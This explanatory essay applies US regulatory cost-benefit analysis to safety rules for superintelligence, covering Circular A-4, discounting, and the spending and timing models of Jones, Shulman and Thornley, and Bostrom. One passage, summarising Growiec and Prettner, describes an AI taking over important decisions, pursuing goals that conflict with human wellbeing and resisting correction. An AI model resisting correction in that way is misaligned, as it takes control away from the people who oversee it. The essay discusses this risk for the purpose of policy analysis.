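# Cost-benefit analysis and safety rules for AI that could exceed human abilities

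## How cost-benefit analysis judges a safety rule

Cost-benefit analysis is a method for judging public decisions. Officials list all the benefits and costs of a proposed rule, express them in money where they can, and adopt the rule if the benefits are larger. US agencies have used this method for decades in fields such as car safety and air quality, but Livermore points out in *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) that they have largely left out catastrophic risks.

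Economists, philosophers and lawyers disagree over whether cost-benefit analysis can be used to judge safety rules for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Such AI could cause an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the human future. Unlike a rule on car brakes, which costs money, a rule on superintelligence mostly delays whatever good the technology would do.

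### The steps of an analysis

President Clinton set the current US procedure in *Executive Order 12866* (1993). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, gives agencies more detailed guidance in Circular A-4.

An agency first names the problem it wants to solve, such as a failure of private markets. It then sets a baseline, which is a forecast of the world without the rule, and measures costs and benefits as differences from that forecast. If truck makers would have fitted better brakes anyway, the analysis leaves out both the lives those brakes save and what they cost. Even this step is hard for AI, because the agency must guess how fast the technology would advance, and how careful its developers would be, if the government did nothing.

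Next, the order requires an agency to consider alternatives, including not regulating at all and options other than a direct command, such as fees, tradable permits or better public information. If the agency does regulate, it should prefer to specify a result and let companies decide how to achieve it.

The analyst then puts a price on the effects of each alternative. Costs include what companies spend on compliance and what the government spends on enforcement. Many benefits have market prices, but avoided deaths do not, so agencies use the value of a statistical life. This is what people will pay for small cuts in their own risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. US agencies use a figure of about that size. Economists estimate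 it largely from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs, and from surveys. The figure reflects how people trade money against small risks, and does not imply that anyone would sell their own life for $10 million.

Take a rule on truck brakes that costs $200 million a year and prevents 30 deaths a year. At $10 million each, the avoided deaths are worth $300 million. The net benefit is $100 million a year, so the rule passes.

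A stricter version of the rule costs $350 million and prevents 36 deaths, for a benefit of $360 million. It also passes, with a net benefit of $10 million. But under the order, agencies should choose the approach with the largest net benefit, which is the looser rule. Saving the six extra lives would cost another $150 million, or $25 million each. Critics of the method tend to dislike this step most, because the agency knowingly accepts six deaths a year that it could have prevented. Defenders reply that the same $150 million might save fifteen people elsewhere.

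Cost-benefit analysis discounts later costs and benefits, counting them for less than present ones by a yearly percentage called the discount rate. At 3 percent, $103 next year counts the same as $100 today. The usual reasons are that money invested now grows and that people prefer to have good things sooner. Suppose the rule limits a workplace chemical instead, and the 30 deaths would have come twenty years after exposure. Each year's $200 million now buys a $300 million benefit twenty years later, which is worth $166 million today at 3 percent and only $78 million at 7 percent. Both values are below the cost, so the rule fails at either rate, though it saves as many people as before.

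Analysts must still describe the effects they don't put a price on. The order requires "a reasoned determination" that a rule's benefits justify its costs. Because the benefits need only "justify" the costs, an agency can adopt a rule whose priced benefits fall short if the unpriced ones seem important enough. The instruction to maximise net benefits also doesn't apply where a statute requires a different approach.

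### Review by the White House

The agency cannot publish a significant rule until the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of OMB, has reviewed it. According to the Center for Effective Government, a watchdog group, OIRA decides which rules count as significant and has 90 days to review them, with one possible extension of 30 days. In *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, a yearly survey of federal regulation, Crews (2026) counted 449 rules that OIRA reviewed in 2025, 98 of them economically significant. Crews put the typical review at about two and a half months.

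Economically significant rules need a full analysis, which puts costs and benefits in numbers as far as possible and compares the rule with reasonable alternatives. A rule usually qualifies if it affects the economy by $100 million or more a year. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, but President Trump revoked that change on 20 January 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order 14094*. OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (May 2026) again shows the $100 million figure. A rule can also count as significant because it raises novel legal or policy issues. A cheap AI rule, such as a duty to report accidents, could therefore go to OIRA without needing a full set of numbers.

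OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) now requires agencies that had historically been independent of the president to send their draft rules to OIRA as well. These agencies include the Federal Trade Commission, which could plausibly regulate AI companies.

The other change adds a test unrelated to net benefit. Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal, and savings from the repeals must offset the new rule's costs. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026) describes such constraints as the administration's most direct route to deregulation. The brake rule has a net benefit of $100 million a year, but the agency would still have to find $200 million a year in savings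 elsewhere before issuing it, because the offset counts only costs. Rules with a national security function are exempt, and the OMB director can exempt others, so an AI safety rule might escape the requirement if the government framed it as a national security measure.

This process starts only when an agency proposes a rule. If no agency proposes one for AI, OIRA has nothing to review, which is Livermore's main complaint about the system.

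### Which Circular A-4 is in force

Agencies today use the 2003 version of Circular A-4. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB issued a revision on 9 November 2023, applied it to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to other final rules from 1 January 2025, and rescinded it in February 2025. Executive Order 14192 had required OMB to revoke the revision and restore the version of 17 September 2003.

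For long-range risks, the two texts differ most in their discount rates. Under the 2003 circular, agencies discount future effects at both 3 and 7 percent. The revision dropped the 7 percent rate, as the National Law Review reported, and started at 2 percent, with lower rates for the distant future that reached 1.1 percent for effects in the 2160s. At 2 percent, the chemical rule's delayed benefit is worth $202 million, just above its $200 million cost, so the rule would have passed in 2024 but would fail now.

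Avoiding a billion dollars of harm a hundred years from now is worth about $52 million today at a 3 percent discount rate and a little over $1 million at 7 percent. Livermore warns that discounting can make even extreme harms look negligible if they are distant enough. How much this matters for AI depends on when a catastrophe could happen. If one could come within ten years, discounting only modestly reduces the value of saving people alive today, but it removes almost all the value of the generations who would have come after them.

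Under the 2003 circular, an agency assessing a rule with effects of $1 billion a year or more should carry out a formal analysis that assigns probabilities to the uncertain quantities and reports the spread of possible results. For smaller rules, it can vary the main assumptions and show how the result changes. If the science is too limited to assign probabilities, the agency may present several plausible scenarios. But the circular has no method for choosing between those scenarios, and that choice can determine the result of the analysis. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) calls this a major blind spot of cost-benefit analysis and describes OMB's guidance since 2003 as vague.

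Under the circular, an agency short of data can also treat waiting as one of its alternatives and compare the value of better information with the harm that people suffer in the meantime. The reasoning comes from the economics of investment. If time will reduce the uncertainty, and acting now commits money that nobody can get back, then the option to wait has value. Acting now gives up that option, so the analyst should count its lost value as a cost of acting now.

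The circular considers delay by the regulator. If a factory installs an expensive filter and the science then changes, the money cannot be recovered, so it may be better to delay the rule. With superintelligence, the irreversible step could be releasing the technology itself, and the same reasoning would then favour delaying the AI. Whether the argument favours delaying the rule or the AI depends on which mistake is harder to undo, and under the circular the analyst must judge that.

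### What the method takes for granted

Car safety and air pollution suit cost-benefit analysis because they meet four conditions. Advanced AI strains each of them.

- There are many similar events. Trucks crash every day, so analysts can count crashes and their errors tend to average out, whereas the first superintelligence arrives once.
- The losses are small next to the whole society. The value of a statistical life comes from choices about tiny personal risks, and Livermore observes that adding up such values for everyone alive still misses what extinction would destroy, because it also cuts off all future lives.
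- Society survives to correct its mistakes. An agency that sets a pollution limit too loosely can tighten it after the hospital data come in, but after an existential catastrophe there would be no one left to revise the rule, or no one with the power to do so.
- The probabilities are good enough to use. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, note that no event has ever killed 5 billion people, their threshold for a global catastrophe, so estimates of such risks have to rest on near-misses, trends and judgement instead of long-run frequencies.

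Leaving out future generations makes the benefit of a precaution look too small, so a rule that passes without them would pass more easily with them. Missing probabilities are a more serious problem because they can push the answer either way. An estimate ten times too high, for example, inflates the benefit tenfold. Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates often don't need to be accurate, only above some low value. That works for cheap precautions, but it is much less reassuring for a rule that holds back a technology for years, because the cost is large and almost as speculative as the risk.

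### How a safety rule causes delay

Some safety rules hardly slow AI development. A duty to report accidents, for example, takes a few people's time. Other rules delay development directly. A government can require a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable AI models, to pass tests or obtain a licence before it trains or releases a new model. It can also limit the computing power used in training, or order a pause.

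A safety rule can also delay AI development indirectly, even if it sets no dates. When a company assigns researchers and computers to safety work, it has fewer left to make models more capable, at least in the short run. The cost of complying also lowers expected profit, so investors may put in less money.

The delay would lead to deaths as well as cost money if advanced AI would have cured diseases or prevented accidents. In the brake example, the tradeoff was between money and deaths. For a rule on superintelligence, it may be between nearly certain deaths spread over the waiting period and uncertain deaths that would happen all at once.

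### The two positions

Those who want to weigh safety against delay think these difficulties call for better analysis. They argue that people will die waiting for treatments that advanced AI might have brought, and that a government that doesn't count these deaths still places a value on those lives without stating it. Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis, applied to catastrophes with plausible estimates, already supports far more precaution than governments now take.

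Opponents of cost-benefit analysis argue that society should not give up any safety to avoid delay. They say that a superintelligence built later would still bring most of the benefits, while an existential catastrophe could never be reversed. They also say that the probability of catastrophe is unknown, so whoever supplies an estimate can get nearly any answer from the calculation. They want the government to set a fixed maximum risk that developers must not exceed, however expensive compliance is and however much delay it causes.

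## How much it is worth paying to reduce the risk of extinction

Under the standard practice of valuing a statistical life at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual US output per head, which is about $85,000. For all 340 million Americans, the total is $34 trillion.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from this sum and builds a model of spending on AI safety. Jones, an economist at Stanford, points out that the payment would protect the rest of people's lives, perhaps forty years or more. If the danger lies within the next two decades, they could spread the payment over that time at about 5 percent of income a year.

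Those amounts are the most that people would pay to remove the whole risk. How much a government should spend also depends on how far the money would lower the risk, which nobody has measured for AI.

Jones also considers the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans cut economic activity by nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. In a survey that Jones cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. If 4 percent of GDP was a reasonable response to the smaller risk, Jones argues, a similar effort could be worthwhile for the larger one. The comparison is loose, as Jones accepts, because the pandemic was short and nobody has shown that 4 percent was the right amount.

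### Jones's model of safety spending

The model has one typical person, who divides income between consumption, c, and spending on safety, x. After T years a single risk of extinction either happens or passes. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the wellbeing from consumption, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x. V is the wellbeing from the rest of life if the danger passes, and β discounts it to the present. The person should keep spending until the last dollar lowers wellbeing from consumption by as much as it raises expected wellbeing from survival.

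Jones measures wellbeing with a standard formula, ū + c^(1−θ)/(1−θ), where c is consumption. He sets θ to 2, which reduces the formula to ū − 1/c. Wellbeing therefore stays below ū however much a person consumes. Each doubling of consumption halves the gap, so a rich person gains little from more goods and a great deal from living longer.

Jones then has to assume how large the risk is and how well safety spending works. The baseline case, which counts only people alive today, has a 1 percent risk of extinction ten years from now, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part, which lowers the total risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

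The best amount to spend is zero when

ξ × T × W < 1

In this condition, ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years of spending, and W is what people would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, ξ is 0.5, T is 10 and W is 0.6, so their product is 3 and spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the product would be 0.3 and the person should spend nothing. The person should also spend nothing if the money were only a fifth as effective as in the baseline.

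In the baseline, the optimal spending on reducing the risk of extinction is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. It falls to 8.3 percent if the risk is half as large and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk.

Because all these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn values. The risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share of that risk from none to all, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger arrives from 5 to 20 years. Jones then repeated the simulations with a future generation as large as the present one, and with risks of up to 10 percent.

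| Simulation | Average best share of GDP a year | Runs where the best share was zero | Runs where it was at least 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk up to 2 percent, present people only | 8.1% | 33.1% | 65.1% |
| Risk up to 2 percent, plus one future generation | 18.4% | 15.0% | 84.2% |
| Risk up to 10 percent, present people only | 20.7% | 12.8% | 86.5% |

These shares are hard to reconcile with Jones's starting calculation, in which eliminating a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 to each person. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. In the baseline, that spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, a reduction worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life.

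The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption and counts ten years of spending when working out how far the risk falls, but counts only one year's lost consumption as the cost. Counting all ten years removes T from the condition above, so the baseline result drops from 3 to 0.3 and the best amount to spend is zero. The simulations use the same method, so their averages are too high as well.

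Large spending can still be worth its cost after this correction if the risk is higher. With a 5 percent risk and Jones's other baseline values, the best amount to spend is about 8 percent of GDP a year. The case for spending therefore depends much more on the size of the risk than the original results suggest.

Smaller programmes can justify their cost with a smaller reduction in risk. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion a year, or a third of 1 percent of GDP. Over ten years that would cost each American about $2,900, so it would be worth the cost if it lowered the risk by 0.03 percentage points. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones suggested spending at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, which would have to lower the risk by about 0.09 percentage points to be worth the cost.

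On Jones's baseline assumptions, spending $100 billion a year for a decade lowers the risk by only about 0.01 points. If the risk of extinction is 1 percent, the programme passes a cost-benefit test only if early spending is nearly three times as effective as Jones assumes. That is plausible, because a government that has spent little can start with the most effective measures, but it is a judgement about safety research and doesn't follow from the value placed on life.

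### Shulman and Thornley's calculation for the United States

Shulman and Thornley apply the steps of an ordinary agency cost-benefit analysis to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, and they don't model wellbeing.

They estimate that the package would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people out of a population of fewer than 9 billion, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that would prevent 181,500 deaths on average. Valuing each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion.

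Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounted at 7 percent a year, the benefit is worth $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, a benefit worth $517 billion. With the inputs they find more reasonable (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, $11.8 million a life and a 3 percent discount rate), the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

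The weakest input is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of possible worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, but they don't estimate the effect of any particular policy in the package.

Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. Using the same cautious values, $10 billion spent on AI would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Few people who take the risk seriously would consider that an unrealistic goal for a research programme.

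Shulman and Thornley think governments deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction should not appeal to the enormous number of people who might live in the future, as philosophers who worry about extinction often do. Many citizens don't accept that it would be a great loss if future people never existed. The argument also implies that almost any sacrifice today is worth making for a tiny cut in the risk. A government that followed it might pay researchers to leave risky fields, build sealed underground colonies and cut Social Security to fund them, and voters would not keep it in office.

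Ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much less spending, because it is based on roughly what people's own safety is worth to them. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, a measure that cost the United States $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would not be worth its cost. They also warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures and other technologies that would lengthen their lives. Shulman and Thornley would also count anything citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the distant future. If each American gave $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors could rebuild after a disaster.

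They argue that stopping there gives up little safety, because the best measures are cheap and later ones act on a risk that those measures have already reduced. If the risk from an engineered disease is 1 percent, and safer laboratories and early detection would each halve it, the first measure adopted removes 0.5 percentage points and the second removes 0.25.

This reasoning is less convincing for superintelligence because it assumes that some cheap measures work. If only a long delay could make the technology safe, the delay might fail a cost-benefit test.

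### How much risk faster growth would justify

A government can also ask whether to allow the technology at all. Jones (2023) worked out how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. The paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, was published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

In the simplest version of the problem, AI makes people 10 percent richer every year, but each year of using it has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the yearly gain is ten times the yearly risk. Today the average American's year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times a year's consumption. This multiple rises as people get richer, since they have more to lose and less need for extra goods.

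How quickly it rises depends on a number Jones calls γ here, which has the same role as θ in the later model. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing however rich people already are. They should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and have taken a total risk of 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, they shouldn't use the AI at all, whether γ is 1 or 2.

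Jones then considers a single gamble, taken when people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table gives the largest risk of extinction worth accepting for each kind of benefit.

| γ | Growth of 10 percent a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10 percent and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
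| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 percent, because wellbeing has a ceiling. With Jones's numbers, a year at today's consumption has a wellbeing of 6 and the ceiling is 7, so no amount of wealth can add more than 1. After discounting, ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway. AI would add the other half, which is about 7 percent of everything people stand to lose.

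Jones, like most economists, prefers values of γ above 1. With γ at 1 or below, infinite consumption would justify any risk of extinction short of certainty, which Jones finds unappealing.

Some evidence suggests a lower γ. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, cites studies finding that the value of a statistical life rises by 0.5 to 1 percent for each 1 percent increase in income, which implies a γ of only about 0.3 to 0.8. With those values, people should accept even larger risks than in the top row of the table.

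But these studies compare people at income levels that already exist, so they can't show how much someone 55 times richer than today's average American would gain from still more goods. The result of the gamble depends on that gain.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does, because extra years aren't subject to the ceiling on wellbeing. If AI also halved the death rate, life expectancy would double from 100 years to 200, and with γ at 2 the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent. For an individual, a lower chance of dying from causes such as cancer can offset the added risk of dying from AI.

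The 29 percent risk applies to a choice between AI now and no AI ever. Jones notes that it may be better to wait if the risk can be lowered first. Someone who could have the same technology ten years later at a much smaller risk should compare AI now with waiting, and would accept a risk far below 29 percent.

People could also face the danger years before they receive most of the gains, which makes the gamble less attractive. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only after AI has taken over the vast majority of tasks, because the remaining human steps hold back the rest. An attacker might need only one weak point, such as a virology laboratory, so the danger could come sooner.

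Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, study transformative AI, which they define as AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They set out four events that could lead to an existential catastrophe:

- Transformative AI arrives.
- It takes over the important decisions.
- Its goals conflict with human wellbeing.
- If its goals are good at first, they later go wrong and it resists correction.

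Catastrophe follows if the first three events happen, or if the first two and the fourth happen without the third. If each step had a probability of one half, the first route would have a probability of 12.5 percent and the second 6.25 percent, for a total risk of 18.75 percent.

Growiec and Prettner find that a typical person would give up a lot to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. If the risk can't be eliminated, that person would often prefer not to develop the technology. As in Jones's model, this preference can reverse only if wellbeing has no upper limit, and even then the person would pay a lot for safety.

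They assume, however, that explosive growth requires people to hand over high-level decisions to AI, because human decisions would be too slow. Under that assumption, people can't get the largest gains without the danger. If people could stay in charge and still receive most of the benefits, they wouldn't need to choose between accepting the danger and giving up the technology.

### Whether the price of a small risk applies to extinction

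The value of a statistical life is a price for small risks. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on Jones's spending model, Chevalier (2025) points out that applying it to extinction assumes the loss of everyone equals the sum of the losses of each person.

Chevalier tests this assumption against US spending on asteroid defence, since a large asteroid could also kill everyone. By Chevalier's rough estimate, the US spent about $3 billion to reduce its risk of being destroyed over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That is about $0.75 million for each American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

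This doesn't show that Americans care less about dying together. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60 percent of adults thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority and only 9 percent thought NASA shouldn't do it. People may find very small probabilities hard to judge, and further spending might achieve less than the first $3 billion did. Congress also chose how much to spend on asteroid defence, and if governments neglect rare disasters, cost-benefit analysis should justify spending more than they budget.

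A better reason to think the sum is too low is that the calculation treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of a tenth of the population. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones acknowledges that many people consider the chance of extinction worse, and that accounting for this would lower the acceptable risk.

#### Limits of wealth

When the risk is large, multiplying it by the value of a life can give a figure higher than most people could ever pay. At $10 million a life, eliminating a 10 percent risk of death would be worth $1 million to each person, or nearly twelve years of output per head.

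A model with a ceiling on wellbeing partly corrects for this, because each further sacrifice hurts more than the last. The correction is small for a 1 percent risk. With γ at 2 and Jones's value for a year of life, someone would give up 5.7 percent of consumption every year for life to escape that risk, compared with 6 percent by multiplication. The correction is much larger for a 10 percent risk. The same person would give up 37.5 percent to escape it, compared with 60 percent by multiplication.

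Poorer people would also pay less for safety and accept more danger in return for growth. In the same model, a year of life for someone who consumes half as much as the average American is worth only 2.5 times that person's own consumption. That person would accept the 2 percent yearly risk that the average American should refuse. An AI catastrophe would kill both people, but no single level of acceptable risk would suit them both.

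#### Future generations and people abroad

In Jones's spending model, adding one future generation nearly doubles the optimal share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk, from 15.8 to 29.5 percent, although the mismatch of units affects both figures.

Giving the future more weight doesn't always favour caution, however. In Jones's gamble for infinite consumption, with γ at 2, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI doesn't change death rates, but raises it from 30.4 to 91.2 percent if AI halves them. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster, and with little discounting the extra people account for most of the total welfare.

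The 91.2 percent figure again depends on the only options being to adopt AI now or never. If people could adopt the same technology safely a few decades later, they would lose little of that long future by waiting, and someone who cares about future generations would have a strong reason to wait.

Most of these calculations also count only American lives, though a catastrophe would kill people everywhere. Shulman and Thornley think there is a good case for including foreign lives, and note that the Biden administration counted harm abroad when it estimated the cost of carbon emissions. They also propose that countries share the expense. The $1 trillion measure that fails a cost-benefit test for the United States alone could then pass for the group.

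Chevalier is less hopeful about cooperation. Each country benefits from the others' spending whether or not it pays, so each has a reason to spend too little. If the United States restricted its own AI developers, other countries might take more risks to gain an advantage. An analysis of a US rule should include that response, because a rule that only moved development to a less careful country could make everyone less safe.

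#### Spending and delay

Jones's spending model takes the arrival of AI as given and calculates how much to spend on making it safer. Lashkari doubts that decisions about safety spending can be separated from decisions about AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops. Jones lists slowing down and investing in safety research as a possible strategy, but the model has no term for the cost of slowing down.

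Delaying advanced AI would do fairly little harm if it only made people wait for more goods, since extra consumption adds little to the wellbeing of people who are already rich. Delaying medical progress would do much more harm. Suppose advanced AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Each year of delay would then add half a percentage point to the average person's risk of death. If a life is valued at $10 million, that is a cost of $50,000 a person. To justify that cost, a safety rule would have to lower the risk of extinction by about half a percentage point for each year of delay.

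## What delaying advanced AI costs

A safety rule that delays advanced AI can harm people in three ways. Some will die of illnesses that the AI would have cured. Others will survive but wait longer for better health and higher incomes. And a country or company that slows down may lose its lead to a rival that doesn't.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) examines the first two costs in detail. Bostrom, a philosopher known for early work on existential risk, notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Nobody knows how many of these deaths a superintelligence could prevent or how soon, because new treatments have to pass trials and reach patients. If it could prevent even a tenth of them, each year of delay would mean about 6 million more deaths.

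The lost income is also large. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), cites estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17.1 to $25.6 trillion a year, about a fifth of world output. A rule on superintelligence would delay only part of that, since people could keep using the AI they already have. In Jones's models, extra wealth adds much less to wellbeing than extra years of life, so the loss from delay depends mostly on deaths.

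### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison its opponents sometimes make. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but will die fairly soon without the operation. The patient can wait for a more skilful surgeon, but may die in the meantime.

The comparison depends on the person-affecting view, the ethical position that only the interests of people who exist, or will exist anyway, count. Everyone alive today will eventually die unless someone finds a cure for ageing, but humanity can continue without one because new generations replace the old. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view for this paper and leaves future generations for later work.

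The simplest version of Bostrom's model offers two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Such people die at a rate of about 0.07 percent a year, so they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

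(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent.

That figure is so high almost entirely because of the assumed length of life. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy by only 20 years, from 40 to 60, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33 percent. Like Jones's gamble, the calculation also compares only launching now with never launching, and leaves out the option of launching later at a lower risk.

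### How long to wait

A simplified case shows how the timing works. Suppose people die at a rate of m a year, and safety research lowers the risk of a catastrophic launch, P, at a rate of k a year. Ignore the years that people live before the launch, and count only their chance of being alive after it. For a launch t years from now, that chance is

e^(−mt) × (1 − P)

The first part is the chance of living until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting a little longer costs m × (1 − P) a year, because some people die who would have survived the launch. It gains k × P a year, because the launch becomes safer. The two are equal when

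P = m / (m + k)

So people should wait until the risk has fallen to that level.

Bostrom uses a death rate of 2.5 percent a year, which matches a life expectancy of 40 years. If the risk of dying from the launch of advanced AI starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, another year of waiting at first lowers a typical person's chance of surviving by 1.25 percentage points, through deaths before the launch, and raises it by 5 points, through a safer launch. After about nine years, the risk is down to 20 percent and both effects are 2 points a year, so people should launch. Waiting until then raises a typical person's chance of surviving from 50 to 64 percent.

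In 2021, Binder published the condition behind this result. As Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. In the example, the chance of a safe launch after nine years is 80 percent and is growing by 2 percentage points a year, a proportional rate of 2.5 percent, which equals the death rate.

Binder, however, was concerned with the survival of humanity, so the background risk in that model is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, causes human extinction first. If that chance is 0.1 percent a year, the launch should wait until the AI risk falls to 1 percent, which takes 39 years instead of nine. The technology and the pace of safety research are the same in both cases, which differ only in whose survival counts.

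Bostrom's full timing model also counts the years people live before the launch and the small death rate that remains after it. The table gives the best waiting times from his formula.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 5% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 20% a year | Falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now | 7 months |
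| 20% | launch now | launch now | 8 months | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 9.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 15 years | 10 years | 4.8 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if safety research is very fast, and often pointless if it is very slow. Bostrom says the best delays are typically under ten years. In the table, that is true for starting risks up to 50 percent, but at 80 percent the best delay is often well over ten years.

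The risk at launch can still be high. In the model, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent of its current value each year, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when there is still a 32 percent chance that everyone dies. Waiting longer would make the launch safer, but too many people would die before it.

The model probably overstates the harm of delay. It assumes that 2.5 percent of people die every year, which gives the right life expectancy but the wrong timing, because most people alive today will die decades from now. About 0.76 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 62 million, die each year. At that rate, the best delay in the simplified case grows from nine years to almost 20, and the risk at launch falls from 20 to 7 percent. The true answer lies between these results because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages.

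### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then adds other features of how people value their lives. The next table shows the results of adding them one after another, for a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year.

| What the model counts | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 9.4 years | 19% |
| The same, with later years discounted at 3 percent | 11.3 years | 15% |
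| The same, with life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| The same, with a dislike of gambling on lifespan | about 8 years | 21% |

Discounting future years, by itself, lengthens the wait. A person who cares less about the distant future gains less from living 1,400 years, so they have less reason to risk the next 40.

If life after the launch would also be much better, discounting instead favors an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants the better life soon. But even if that life were infinitely good, people in this example should wait more than three years, because waiting makes the launch safer and so improves their chance of reaching it.

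Most people also wouldn't accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom allows for this by using estimates from health economics to make each extra year worth slightly less than the one before. This makes the wait a little longer.

The best date also differs from person to person. In the simplified case, someone with a 5 percent chance of dying each year should accept a launch at a 33 percent risk. A healthy 20-year-old, looking only at this year's chance of dying, should wait until the risk is below 1 percent. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, it should therefore allow less delay.

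That argument assumes the poor and sick would receive the new treatments. If superintelligence mainly helped the citizens of the country that built it, everyone else would share the danger but get few of the benefits. Bostrom leaves that kind of inequality out of the paper.

### Developing fast and pausing before release

In the models so far, safety research progresses steadily. But Bostrom expects this research to speed up sharply once developers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent. They could then study the real system, try to make it fail under controlled conditions, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress before the easier problems run out.

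If work on a finished system reduces risk faster than work on early systems, a pause is worth much more late in development than early. For example, if the risk is 50 percent and work on early systems reduces it by 10 percent a year, a six-month pause lowers it to 47 percent. If work on the finished system reduced the risk by 90 percent a year, the same pause would lower it to 16 percent.

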